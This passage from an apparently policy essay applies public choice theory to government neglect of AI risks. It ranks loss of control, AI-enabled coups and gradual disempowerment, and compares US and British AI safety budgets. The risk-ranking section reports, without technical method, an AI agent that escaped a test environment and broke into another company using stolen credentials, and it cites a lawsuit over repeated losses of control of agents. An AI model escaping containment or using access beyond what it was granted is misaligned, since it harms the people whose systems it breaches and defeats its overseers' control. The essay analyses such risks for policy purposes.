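Leigh argued in an earlier book that preventing nuclear war and preventing bioterrorism are "fundamentally problems of government", because governments control armies, collect taxes and supply public goods. The economist Christopher Coyne replied in a review for The Independent Review, a journal of the Independent Institute, that governments often cause these dangers. Nuclear weapons exist because governments built them. Armies may protect people, but they can also damage the environment and make other countries feel threatened, so governments produce public bads as well as public goods.

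Coyne also draws on the historian Robert Higgs, who found that governments expand their powers in a crisis and keep some of them afterwards. A state that took emergency control of AI companies after an accident might never give it up.

Coyne's point about nuclear weapons applies only partly to AI. Governments are solely responsible for the danger from nuclear weapons, but private companies have built the leading AI models, and a company could lose control of one even if no government used AI. Governments do, however, decide whether to put AI in charge of weapons or use it to watch their citizens.

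He also thinks Leigh overlooks what ordinary people can do. The historian Lawrence Wittner has argued that a worldwide movement against nuclear weapons helped restrain governments from using them after 1945. Millions of people took part, although Olson's theory implies that most of them would stay at home. But the movement worked by putting pressure on governments, so citizens and governments both helped prevent war.

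### When rulers gain from the danger

Unlike a pandemic, from which negligent officials gain little, military AI, mass surveillance and the seizure of power may benefit the people who would have to limit the danger. The missing protections against these risks are limits on government, such as a law that forbids the police to track every citizen, or a court that can enforce it.

Military AI gives defence ministries larger budgets and their suppliers more contracts. Niskanen chose the US Department of Defense as his example of a "pure" bureau, one that is funded entirely by a budget and sells nothing by the unit. Generals have good reason to want reliable AI weapons, so they may fund research on reliability, especially if they fear a rival's weapons. This research could make loss of control less likely. It could also make a coup more likely, because an army of perfectly obedient machines would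 help a president carry one out, unless the machines were built to refuse unlawful orders.

Surveillance raises a similar problem. One proposal for preventing dangerous AI development is to build monitoring devices into AI chips. Ball warns that a device able to inspect a chip's computations would at least create a security weakness, and at worst would let the government spy on all AI computing. He cites the precedent of Chinese-linked hackers who got into American phone networks, partly through systems that the law required for wiretaps. The danger depends partly on the design, since a chip that reported only its location would reveal much less.

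Rulers sometimes accept limits on their own power, usually because they expect to lose it one day. Suppose a party gains 10 from a surveillance system while it governs and loses 15 when its rivals govern. A party with an even chance of holding office loses 2.5 on average from the system, so it should vote for strict limits. But a party that is more than 60% sure of staying in power will want to keep the system. By this reasoning, governments are least willing to limit themselves where they are hardest to remove, which is where limits matter most. AI could make the problem worse by helping a government stay in office. Giving an agency more money does not help if it answers to the people it is supposed to restrain.

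### Who the American testing centre answers to

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. In April the administration appointed a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been filling in since.

By June the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan, first reported by The Information, for three senior CAISSI officials to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. On 8 November the Associated Press,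 citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. None of these reports gives an example, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if this had happened, because the centre no longer publishes its results. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency publishes its crash-test data. An official who tried to hide a bad crash test would have to explain why the result was missing.

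A White House official told The Information that the change was made because problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. The White House did not answer specific questions from the Associated Press about CAISSI, but said that President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. Others argue that working closely with the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

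The official's reason is plausible for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The president would want to know if a new model could help someone shut down the power grid, and a short chain of command would get the warning to him sooner. Secrecy may also be justified, since a detailed report on a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker choose which model to use. But CAISI could report to the White House and still publish a safe summary.

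CAISI's independence matters more if a test result would embarrass the president, or if the president is the source of the risk. Suppose CAISI found that a model the government wanted to use would help officials spy illegally on their opponents. If its staff could tell only the White House, the finding would protect nobody. Doubling its budget would allow it to run more tests, but the results would still go only to the White House.

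Other checks on the administration also look weak. In August the Commerce Department removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to the Office of Senator Wyden (2026). The policy covers the whole department, and Wyden was mostly concerned about the census and economic statistics. The administration has also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing of AI models, despite a September agreement to settle a public records dispute, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

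Congress has had little more success. In the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's leading Democrat, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her requests in nearly two years. Wyden and Lofgren have a reason to look partly because they are political opponents of the president. Democrats will control the House from January, so they will be able to subpoena documents through its committees. The administration could fight a subpoena in court for months, and by then the models in question may be out of date.

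## Which AI risks the theory ranks as most neglected

Public choice theory predicts that states will neglect three AI risks most: gradual loss of human influence, loss of control, and seizure of power. It predicts less neglect of biological attack, and less still of cyberattack on infrastructure. Because the ranking is based on the incentives of voters, politicians, officials and companies, and not on what governments spend or forbid, it can be tested against budgets and laws.

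A theory that predicted neglect everywhere would be hard to test, so this ranking also includes AI-made sexual images of real people, a harm that governments should find easy to act on. These images can do lasting damage to their victims, but they are not a catastrophe on the scale of the other five risks.

### Comparing the risks

*Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) argues that catastrophic risks differ in their "anatomies" and need different remedies. The table scores five features that affect how well a state protects people. The scores are for the United States, where most leading AI companies are. A score of 0 means the feature favours protection, 2 means it favours neglect, and 1 is in between.

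| Risk | Harm abroad | Precedents | Delay | Who is organised (for protection / against) | Does the state gain? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of human influence | Some (1) | None clear (2) | Decades (2) | Some professions / most employers (1) | Yes: savings and control (2) | 8 |
| Loss of control | Up to 96% (2) | Near misses (2) | Years or decades (1) | Safety groups and their donors / most AI companies (1) | Indirectly (1) | 7 |
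| Seizure of power with AI | Some, perhaps most (1) | Coups without AI (1) | Years (1) | Opposition parties and courts / some officials and executives (1) | Yes, for its rulers (2) | 6 |
| AI-aided biological attack | Up to 96% (2) | Pandemics and small attacks (1) | Little (0) | Health agencies / some DNA suppliers and laboratories (1) | Hardly (0) | 4 |
| AI-aided cyberattack on infrastructure | Little (0) | Many (0) | None (0) | Banks, hospitals and utilities / software makers (0) | Somewhat (1) | 1 |
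| AI-made sexual images | Little (0) | Many (0) | None (0) | Parents and campaigners / app makers (0) | No (0) | 0 |

The categories overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control broadly enough to include people passively ceding control to AI. The table lists that under gradual loss of influence and uses "loss of control" only for AI systems that actively escape control.

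### Where and when the harm falls

If AI systems that escaped control or a pathogen that spread worldwide harmed everyone equally, about 96% of the harm would fall outside the United States. A seizure of power would first harm one country's citizens, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that whoever took over the country with the most advanced AI might go on to control the rest of the world. If people lose influence gradually, each society suffers mostly from its own choices, though it may make those choices to keep up with its rivals. A cyberattack on American power stations mainly harms Americans, and victims of sexual images can complain to their own representatives.

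Tan shows how harm to others distorts a decision even when the decision-maker takes full account of its own losses. Suppose one of two players can deploy a powerful AI and win a prize worth V. Deployment costs I and works safely with probability π, and a catastrophe would cost each player D. If the winner takes everything, the leading player gains on average from deploying when

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π

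For the two players together, the prize has to be larger, because both would suffer the catastrophe:

V > [I + 2(1 − π)D] / π

If I is 10, D is 100 and π is 0.9, the leader deploys for any prize above about 22, although the two together gain only if the prize is at least 33. If the leader would bear only 4% of the harm, as the United States would in a global catastrophe, the total loss is 2,500 and only a prize of at least 289 would justify deployment. The gap between this and the leader's threshold is smaller if other countries share the benefits of the AI.

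Cyberattacks and sexual images do harm immediately, and someone could attempt an AI-aided biological attack during the current president's term. Loss of control could also come soon, but forecasters expect most of the risk after 2030. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that a coup would require AI far more capable than any that existed then, and that many researchers expected such AI within five or ten years. Gradual loss of influence would probably take longest, because people would have to hand over one task after another.

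### What has happened before

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California's attorney general sued in November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the lawsuit alleges OpenAI officials told his office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. Loss of control still scores 2 because none of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. If voters began to treat them as warnings of a catastrophe, the score would fall to 1.

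Biological attack scores 1 because pandemics are familiar but successful attacks are not. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh cites 33 attacks that caused 806 injuries, 751 of them from a single poisoning of salad bars in Oregon in 1984. Leigh also mentions a more worrying precedent, in which researchers spent about $100,000 building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from an international group of experts that AI is lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology.

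There have been many coups, but none by AI, and no society has gradually lost its influence to machines. The nearest comparison in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is with states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can listen to their citizens less because they need little tax from them. By contrast, cyberattacks and sexual images are common enough that politicians can easily picture the next case.

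### Who is organised

Loss of control would score 2 here if philanthropists and Anthropic stopped funding campaigns against it. Even the staff of AI companies may have little selfish reason to join these campaigns. *AI risk and the rational voter*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical worker whose research raises the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. At $13 million per life, the worker's own added risk of death amounts to a loss of $130, far less than a month's salary. But the research also causes about 80,000 deaths in expectation, a loss of about $1 trillion.

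Most employers and ministries can save money by giving work to AI. Doctors and lawyers may resist, but they are defending their own jobs more than human influence in general. Few AI researchers work on the problem either. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found none on deskilling, the loss of abilities through reliance on AI. A keyword search misses papers that use other terms, but the result suggests that few experts are pressing governments to act.

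Opposition parties, judges and civil liberties groups would be among the first to suffer from a seizure of power, so they have reason to resist one, though the plotters may know much more about the AI than they do. Health agencies want money for biological defences, while some DNA suppliers and laboratories would rather avoid the cost of checks. Banks, hospitals and utilities are well organised and can press software makers for safer products. Parents' groups and children's charities already campaign against sexual images, and few politicians want to defend the makers of apps that undress people.

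### What the state gains

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments may welcome AI officials because they cost less than human ones in the long run, do not build up power of their own, and do not refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would also depend less on its citizens.

Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Some of these people would have to approve the safeguards. But a president who does not know who might seize power has good reason to want protection, and any president should fear that an AI company has built military systems that secretly obey its chief executive. The state's gain therefore deserves a 2 only for coups by its own leaders and a 0 for coups by a company, which lowers the total for company coups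 to 4, the same as for biological attack.

A state gains nothing from losing control of AI, but it gains military and economic power from AI that might escape its control. It has little use for a pathogen that could spread among its own people. Its spies may want some software flaws left unfixed so they can exploit them abroad, which gives the state a small interest in weak cybersecurity. It gains nothing from AI-generated sexual images.

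### How far the ranking depends on the weights

Adding up the scores assumes all five features matter equally, which nobody has shown. But some of the ranking holds however the features are weighted. On every feature, sexual images score 0, cyberattack scores no higher than any of the top three risks, and biological attack scores no higher than loss of control.

The features conflict on the rest of the ranking, so the order depends on how much each one counts. If harm abroad counts more than twice as much as each other feature, loss of control moves to the top. If it counts more than three times as much, biological attack also moves above seizure of power. If the state's gain counts more than twice as much as each other feature, seizure of power moves above loss of control. If the state's gain counts for nothing, seizure of power drops to a tie with biological attack. A reader who thinks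 politicians mostly want votes should give the last column less weight than one who thinks they mostly want power.

Gradual disempowerment's place at the top of the ranking is the least certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this risk for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalls, the danger governments have neglected will be smaller than the table implies.

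The ranking is also based on incentives, not on how large each danger is or how much spending could reduce it. Some useful steps against gradual loss of influence would be cheap. For example, *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests measuring AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. Without these figures, a government may not notice the problem until it is hard to reverse.

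### Five predictions

Each of these predictions comes with an observation that would count against it.

1. Spending favours familiar threats. Governments should spend more on AI-aided cyberattacks and biological attacks than on the top three risks, because they already have agencies for security and disease. The University of Cambridge's *Climate change, pandemics, biodiversity loss* notes that defence establishments often have procedures for extreme risks that other parts of government lack. It would count against the prediction if several governments spent more on loss of control than on AI-aided cyberattacks before any serious accident.

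2. Binding rules favour identifiable victims. Legislators should forbid sexual images sooner, and in more countries, than they limit AI systems that might escape control. An image shows who has suffered, and a court can examine it. It would count against the prediction if enforceable limits on loss of control came first or spread as fast.

3. Protection rises after incidents and then fades. Schauer and Zeckhauser observe that governments increasingly make rules after notorious events, which are often unrepresentative. It would count against the prediction if protection rose just as much without an incident, or if it were still at its peak four years after one although nothing similar had happened since. The incidents of 2026 are too recent to test whether protection fades.

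4. The largest beneficiary spends disproportionately. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, so the United States should spend more than eight times as much on protections that benefit every country, such as published safety research. It would count against the prediction if Britain spent a larger share of its income.

5. Rules weaken where a few firms bear the cost. Between the first draft and the final law, legislators should cut the duties that cost leading AI companies most, and leave alone those whose cost is spread over taxpayers. It would count against the prediction if strict duties regularly survived the united opposition of those companies without a scandal to help them.

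Other causes can easily produce the same patterns. A 2023 US presidential order required developers of powerful AI models to share safety information with the government, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that this requirement disappeared when the administration changed. Protection faded because a new president took office, not because voters forgot an accident.

The fifth prediction raises a similar difficulty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that companies lobby against costs that appear in their accounts, while nobody lobbies for benefits that go unrecorded. It cites a study which found that the European Union's data-protection law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% and hit smaller firms hardest. Large firms may have shaped the law to suit themselves, but smaller firms would also suffer more if every firm had to pay for the same lawyers and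 software. The drafts of a law are therefore better evidence of large firms' influence than its effects are.

### Other explanations for weak protection

Governments may do little about the risk of losing control of AI because officials sincerely think the chance is near zero. By their own estimate, they would be right to spend almost nothing on it. The US Congress has at least recognised the general danger. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) describes a 2022 US law on managing global catastrophic risks, which lists threats from emerging technologies alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

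If states protect too little against a risk because officials underestimate it, protection should increase when officials' estimates rise, even if voters take no notice. Public choice theory predicts that protection will barely change until voters or lobbyists demand it. Observing such cases would reveal more than interviewing officials. An official whose career gains nothing from studying a risk may never learn enough to worry about it, so interviews would not settle which explanation is right.

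A second possibility is that the technology is too new. Legislatures are slow, and the most capable AI models are only months old. If this is the main obstacle, protection should be similarly weak against all harms that appeared at about the same time, and should improve at a similar pace. Public choice theory instead predicts that protection will catch up for cyberattacks and sexual images but lag for the top three risks.

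The American government can act quickly on a new model, though asking two companies to wait is much easier than passing a law. In 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while the model's capabilities were assessed, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). It had already told Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyber capabilities.

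Governments may also neglect AI risks because they lack expertise. A ministry without engineers cannot write good rules for AI. Public choice theorists can reply that governments hire experts when they want them, as in defence, so a shortage may itself be a sign of neglect. Comparing countries before and after they set up a capable testing centre would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the problem is a lack of expertise, new rules should follow the centre's findings on every risk. If incentives matter more, governments may act only on its findings about cyberattacks, even after years of reports on loss of control.

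Finally, a government that expects to know more next year may be wise to wait. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that some researchers and policymakers propose overly harsh rules because they compare real AI, which has risks, with an imaginary world that has none. But a government with good reasons to wait would fund tests and accident reports in the meantime and, as Wiener recommends, act earliest against irreversible harms. If governments instead act first on harms they could correct later and leave irreversible ones unaddressed, good reasons for waiting cannot fully explain the delay.

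### Explaining too much

Public choice theory can explain almost any outcome, but an explanation chosen after the outcome is known is not a prediction. If a government spends little on AI safety, the explanation can be Downs's ignorant voters, and if it spends a lot, Niskanen's budget-seeking agency. Similarly, a weak rule can be explained by companies capturing the regulator, and a strict one by leading companies wanting to keep out rivals.

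Some exceptions to the theory's predictions are legitimate if there is separate evidence for them. Wilson expected the public to defeat an organised industry when a policy entrepreneur could use a scandal. A strict rule on loss of control would fit the theory if it followed a scandal and had a policy entrepreneur behind it, but would count against the theory if it had neither. Similarly, if the United States spends less than its share, Sandler's concept of joint products is a fair explanation only if there is evidence that the countries that spend more keep more of the benefit at home.

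Anyone who ranks these risks in late 2026 already knows some of the results, including which harms have led to new laws. That knowledge can influence a score even when the scorer tries to ignore it. A good match between the ranking and current policy is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been if someone had published the scores in 2020.

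## What governments spend on AI safety

The 2026 budgets are a first test of these predictions. They mostly support the prediction about familiar threats, since most new money has gone to defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks. They contradict the prediction about burden sharing, because Britain spends almost six times as much as the United States on its AI testing centre, although its economy is about an eighth the size.

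### The American testing centre

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. Its funding from Congress has hardly changed since it began. In a joint letter to the House, Public Knowledge (2025) and other groups noted that the law for fiscal 2024 let NIST use up to $10 million a year for the centre, and that Congress had extended the law through 2025. (An American fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.)

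For fiscal 2026 Congress kept the same figure. The agreement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for CAISI, the centre that tests models for dangers. CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology. By IFP's count, that brought its money for fiscal 2026 to about $15 million, or 4 cents per American.

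For fiscal 2027, the administration asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to a June budget briefing by NIST (2026). The same request would have cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million, so the administration evidently gave CAISI some priority.

In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise a smaller amount for it, $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right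 amount.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a more mundane reason. A House rule stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. Both accounts may be true. Either way, the bill would authorise less than the administration had requested.

In early December, Congress still had not passed a full budget for fiscal 2027, which had begun two months earlier. The government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws usually keep spending close to the previous year's level, so CAISI probably began the fiscal year without a funding increase.

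The Senate bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, but the Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists no separate figure for CAISI. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reports that the chambers also disagree about broader science spending. Senate appropriators, unlike the House, want modest increases for the National Science Foundation and for NASA's science programmes.

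### What a larger centre would do

IFP estimated how much money CAISI would need to carry out the tasks in the government's AI Action Plan. A limited centre would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests and write basic standards, but would have little capacity to work with companies or other countries. A centre able to do everything in the plan would cost $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

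Of the $84 million, $24.6 million would pay for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for watching the field and running the tests, $10.2 million for sharing the results and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government. The remaining $32 million would cover computing, contracts and other staff. IFP consulted testing organisations and assumed that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads.

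Judging by the estimate, CAISI seems unable to do its job. But the estimate does not measure underprovision, because IFP priced a list of tasks without estimating how much each would lower the risk of a catastrophe. Some of the tasks, such as representing American interests in international standards bodies, have little to do with catastrophe.

### A small budget with few obvious enemies

Lobbying by AI companies does not easily explain why CAISI gets so little money. A law that forced companies to test their models would cost a few firms a lot, but CAISI is funded by taxpayers. A budget of $84 million would cost each American about 25 cents a year. In Wilson's terms this is majoritarian politics, because both the costs and the benefits are spread across many people. Companies might still fear that a stronger CAISI would lead to stricter rules.

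In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations urged the House to increase funding for NIST's AI work. The signatories included safety campaigners, universities, the software company Workday and a software trade association. No leading AI developer signed in its own name.

A more likely cause is that few voters would notice a larger CAISI. NIST's budget for fiscal 2026 also contained $663 million for outside projects picked by members of Congress, many of them buildings, which is about 66 times the most that CAISI could receive from the same law. A member of Congress can take credit for a new laboratory back home but can't show voters an attack that CAISI's tests prevented. The projects may well be worthwhile. Healy and Malhotra found that presidents gained no votes from disaster projects that benefited a whole town, but members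 of Congress seem to expect some reward for theirs.

NIST's leaders share responsibility for the shortage with Congress. According to IFP, they have considerable freedom over how to spend roughly 70% of the agency's main research account. They could give CAISI tens of millions of dollars more without a vote in Congress, although the money would come from other NIST laboratories, which would probably object.

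### Britain's October package

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most powerful models before companies release them. In summer 2026, Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. That puts AISI's budget at just under $90 million (about £65 million) a year and gives it nearly twice as much money per employee as CAISI.

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the British government announced a large package of new spending in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AISI will get another £120 million, and £165 million will go to biosecurity (Ingham, *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, 2026). The biosecurity money is the largest single item (EconoTimes, *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget*, 2026). It includes £100 million for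 a national laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. A further £130 million will pay for AI cyber defence (Stan, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, 2026).

These three items total £415 million, about two-thirds of a package worth just over £600 million. The rest mostly promotes the British AI industry and the use of AI, with £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund and smaller sums for chip design and local partnerships.

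Britain is plainly spending more on promoting AI than on protecting people from it. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* describes a £1.1 billion plan to give the country more control over critical digital resources. In August the government also opened a £100 million competition for British AI start-ups, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), though the two sums may partly overlap. Public choice theory predicts that money will go to policies like these, whose winners are identifiable and know what they have received.

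### Comparing countries

Few other countries publish funding figures for comparable centres. In its 2024 federal budget, Canada promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. Singapore opened its Digital Trust Centre in 2022 with S$50 million and made it the national AI safety institute two years later. The table lists these sums alongside the American and British ones.

| Country and period | Amount | What the money covers | Source |
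|---|---|---|---|
| United States, fiscal 2024 and 2025 | Up to $10 million a year | CAISI, from Congress | Public Knowledge |
| United States, fiscal 2026 | About $15 million | CAISI, including half of its loan | IFP |
| United States, fiscal 2026 | At least $55 million | All of NIST's AI research, CAISI included | Federal Budget IQ |
| United States, fiscal 2027 | $28 million requested | CAISI | NIST |
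| United States, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year in a House bill | CAISI | Roll Call |
| Britain, mid-2026 | Just under $90 million a year (about £65 million) | AISI | Calculated from Transformer |
| Britain, October 2026 | £120 million extra | AISI | Ingham |
| Britain, October 2026 | £165 million | Biosecurity | EconoTimes |
| Britain, October 2026 | £130 million | AI cyber defence | Stan |
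| Canada, from 2024 | C$50 million over five years | AI safety institute | Federal budget |
| Singapore, from 2022 | S$50 million | Digital Trust Centre | Singapore government |

Elsewhere, spending on AI safety is harder to separate from other spending. The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which cover issues such as copyright as well as the dangers of the most capable models. South Korea's AI safety institute is part of a state electronics laboratory, and Japan's is part of an agency that promotes information technology. China's counterpart is a network of existing institutes. A country missing from the table may therefore still spend money on AI safety.

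The rows that do exist are not strictly comparable, because governments may spend less than they promise. A president can request $28 million for CAISI, a committee can authorise $20 million, and Congress can then provide $10 million. The agency may never receive even the money Congress has provided. In a "pocket rescission", the president asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before it responds. A bipartisan Senate deal on stopgap funding in August left out language to restrict the practice, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026).

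Governments also tend to announce several years' funding at once. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the £120 million for AISI but not how many years it covers. The money would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, but would raise it by about 60%, or £40 million a year, if spread over three.

Governments don't label much of their spending relevant to AI safety as safety spending. Research councils pay for work on how AI models reach their answers, which could count as safety research or simply as computer science. Armies test whether their AI weapons are reliable, and intelligence agencies study what hostile governments could do with AI but keep their budgets secret. Leaving out all this spending makes an estimate too low, but including every project on reliable software makes it far too high.

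Some of a testing centre's budget also pays for things other than protection. NIST said that more money for CAISI would speed up innovation, promote "America's technological and marketplace dominance", and pay for tests related to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological threats. The centre would also analyse leading Chinese models. A report on how far China is behind may help American trade officials without making anyone safer. By contrast, the laboratory that monitors for engineered pathogens in Britain should also detect natural ones.

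### Britain pays more than its share

Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances predicts that the United States, whose economy is larger than Britain's, will pay more than its proportional share of the cost of protecting everyone. Just to match the share of national income that Britain spends on AISI, the United States would have to raise CAISI's budget from about $15 million to about $700 million.

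IFP makes a similar comparison using government budgets and arrives at $850 million. That looks too high, because the American federal budget of about $7 trillion is only about four times Britain's total public spending, which would put the equivalent closer to $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending. Even $350 million is over 20 times CAISI's funding.

The prediction also fails on a broader count. NIST's entire AI research budget is $55 million, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency, would get $414 million under the Senate's bill. Even if both budgets are counted in full, their total of $469 million is well short of $700 million, and the count for Britain includes only AISI. Secret spending could close the gap, since $700 million is less than a tenth of 1% of the $831 billion proposed for the American military in fiscal 2026. But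 Britain has secret programmes too, and nobody outside government can compare the two countries' secret spending.

Canada also spends a larger share of its income on its institute than the United States does. The Canadian institute costs about US$7 million a year, and the American economy is about thirteen times the size of Canada's, so Canada's share is roughly six times as large. Most small countries, though, have no such institute and contribute almost nothing. These are the free riders that Olson and Zeckhauser expected, and a comparison of only the countries that founded an institute leaves them out. Their theory correctly predicts how little most small countries contribute, but it is wrong about the United States, the largest country.

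One explanation is that the American government can influence AI companies without paying for tests, since most of the leading developers are American. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, CAISI had only a minor role in these decisions. Britain has no comparable power over companies in California, but it can offer them skilled testers and in return learn early what the next models can do.

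That exchange seems to work. The safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. A government that only wanted the prestige of having an institute would have less reason to involve it so closely in government work.

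British ministers do talk about national standing. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain must be able to "protect its people and shape its own future", according to Hürriyet Daily News. Stan quotes a minister saying the country "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". These remarks are weak evidence of motive, because ministers would probably say the same about any technology they were paying for. They also fit the £1.1 billion sovereignty plan better than they fit AISI, which mainly tests other countries' technology.

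Expertise doesn't explain the gap well. Transformer describes CAISI's staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend. CAISI could hire more such people if it had the money. Britain's AISI has a larger staff mostly because of its spending, though a good reputation may now make it easier for AISI to ask for more money.

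Sandler's theory of joint products fits only part of the evidence. Britain keeps the benefit of advice to its ministers. But when AISI finds a weakness and the developer repairs it, every user of the model is safer, and fewer than one in a hundred people in the world live in Britain. The United States gets much of that benefit free. CAISI and AISI have agreed to share research and testing, so American officials may feel less need to pay for their own, in which case the United States would be free riding on a smaller country.

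Private money also complicates the comparison, because counting American philanthropists' spending as part of the national effort would narrow the gap. That would show that some rich Americans partly make up for their government's lower spending, not that the government behaves as the theory predicts.

### Which threats get the money

Britain's October package fits the prediction that familiar threats come first. Biosecurity and cyber defence together received £295 million. AISI received £120 million, less than either of those items, and it must spend only part of that on loss of control because it also tests for biological and cyber dangers. None of the main items is aimed at preventing a seizure of power with AI. The package includes some economic research, which may help to show where people are handing work to machines, but this would not be enough to keep people in control.

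The American request similarly lists cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats, but not loss of control. According to the House Science Committee's record, members agreed by voice vote to have CAISI also assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. People could lose control of such research if it moved faster than they could check it. The committee added no money for this task, so CAISI would have to fund it from the $20 million.

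Officials may favour cyber and biological defences partly because they know what to buy. A ministry can order a laboratory or a program that searches hospital software for flaws, whereas researchers still disagree about how to keep a very capable AI system under control. But governments also know how to buy research, and the disagreement is a reason to fund research into several methods.

The sums do not show which threat a government neglects most. Britain gave slightly more new money to biosecurity than to cyber defence, although the ranking by incentives predicts that governments neglect cyberattacks less than biological threats. Britain already had a cyber security agency, and banks and power companies pay for much of their own protection, so biosecurity may have received more new money because it had less existing funding.

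### Before and after the incidents

Public choice theory also predicts that governments will spend more after an incident than before it. Congress gave CAISI the same $10 million in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, while AI models improved enormously. The first sign of an increase was the administration's request for fiscal 2027, which came before the scare over Mythos and GPT-5.5. The June vote for $20 million came after the scare, but the administration had already requested more.

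Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that progress might come in bursts, with nothing happening for a while until people got hurt or scared. Then, Bullock said, "there might be a lot of interest in suddenly beefing up CAISI". Later in the year, companies disclosed break-ins by AI models, which gave people reason to be scared, but by early December Congress had not given CAISI more money.

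Britain acted faster. Its package came about six weeks after Anthropic's last disclosure, on 9 September, and Hürriyet Daily News says the incidents had increased the pressure on governments. In a statement before the Budget, the government cited "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". The timing fits the prediction, but Britain would have held a Budget that autumn anyway, and it had changed its chancellor since the previous Budget. Incidents also can't explain why AISI was already much better funded than CAISI, because Britain set up AISI in 2023, before any accident had frightened the public.

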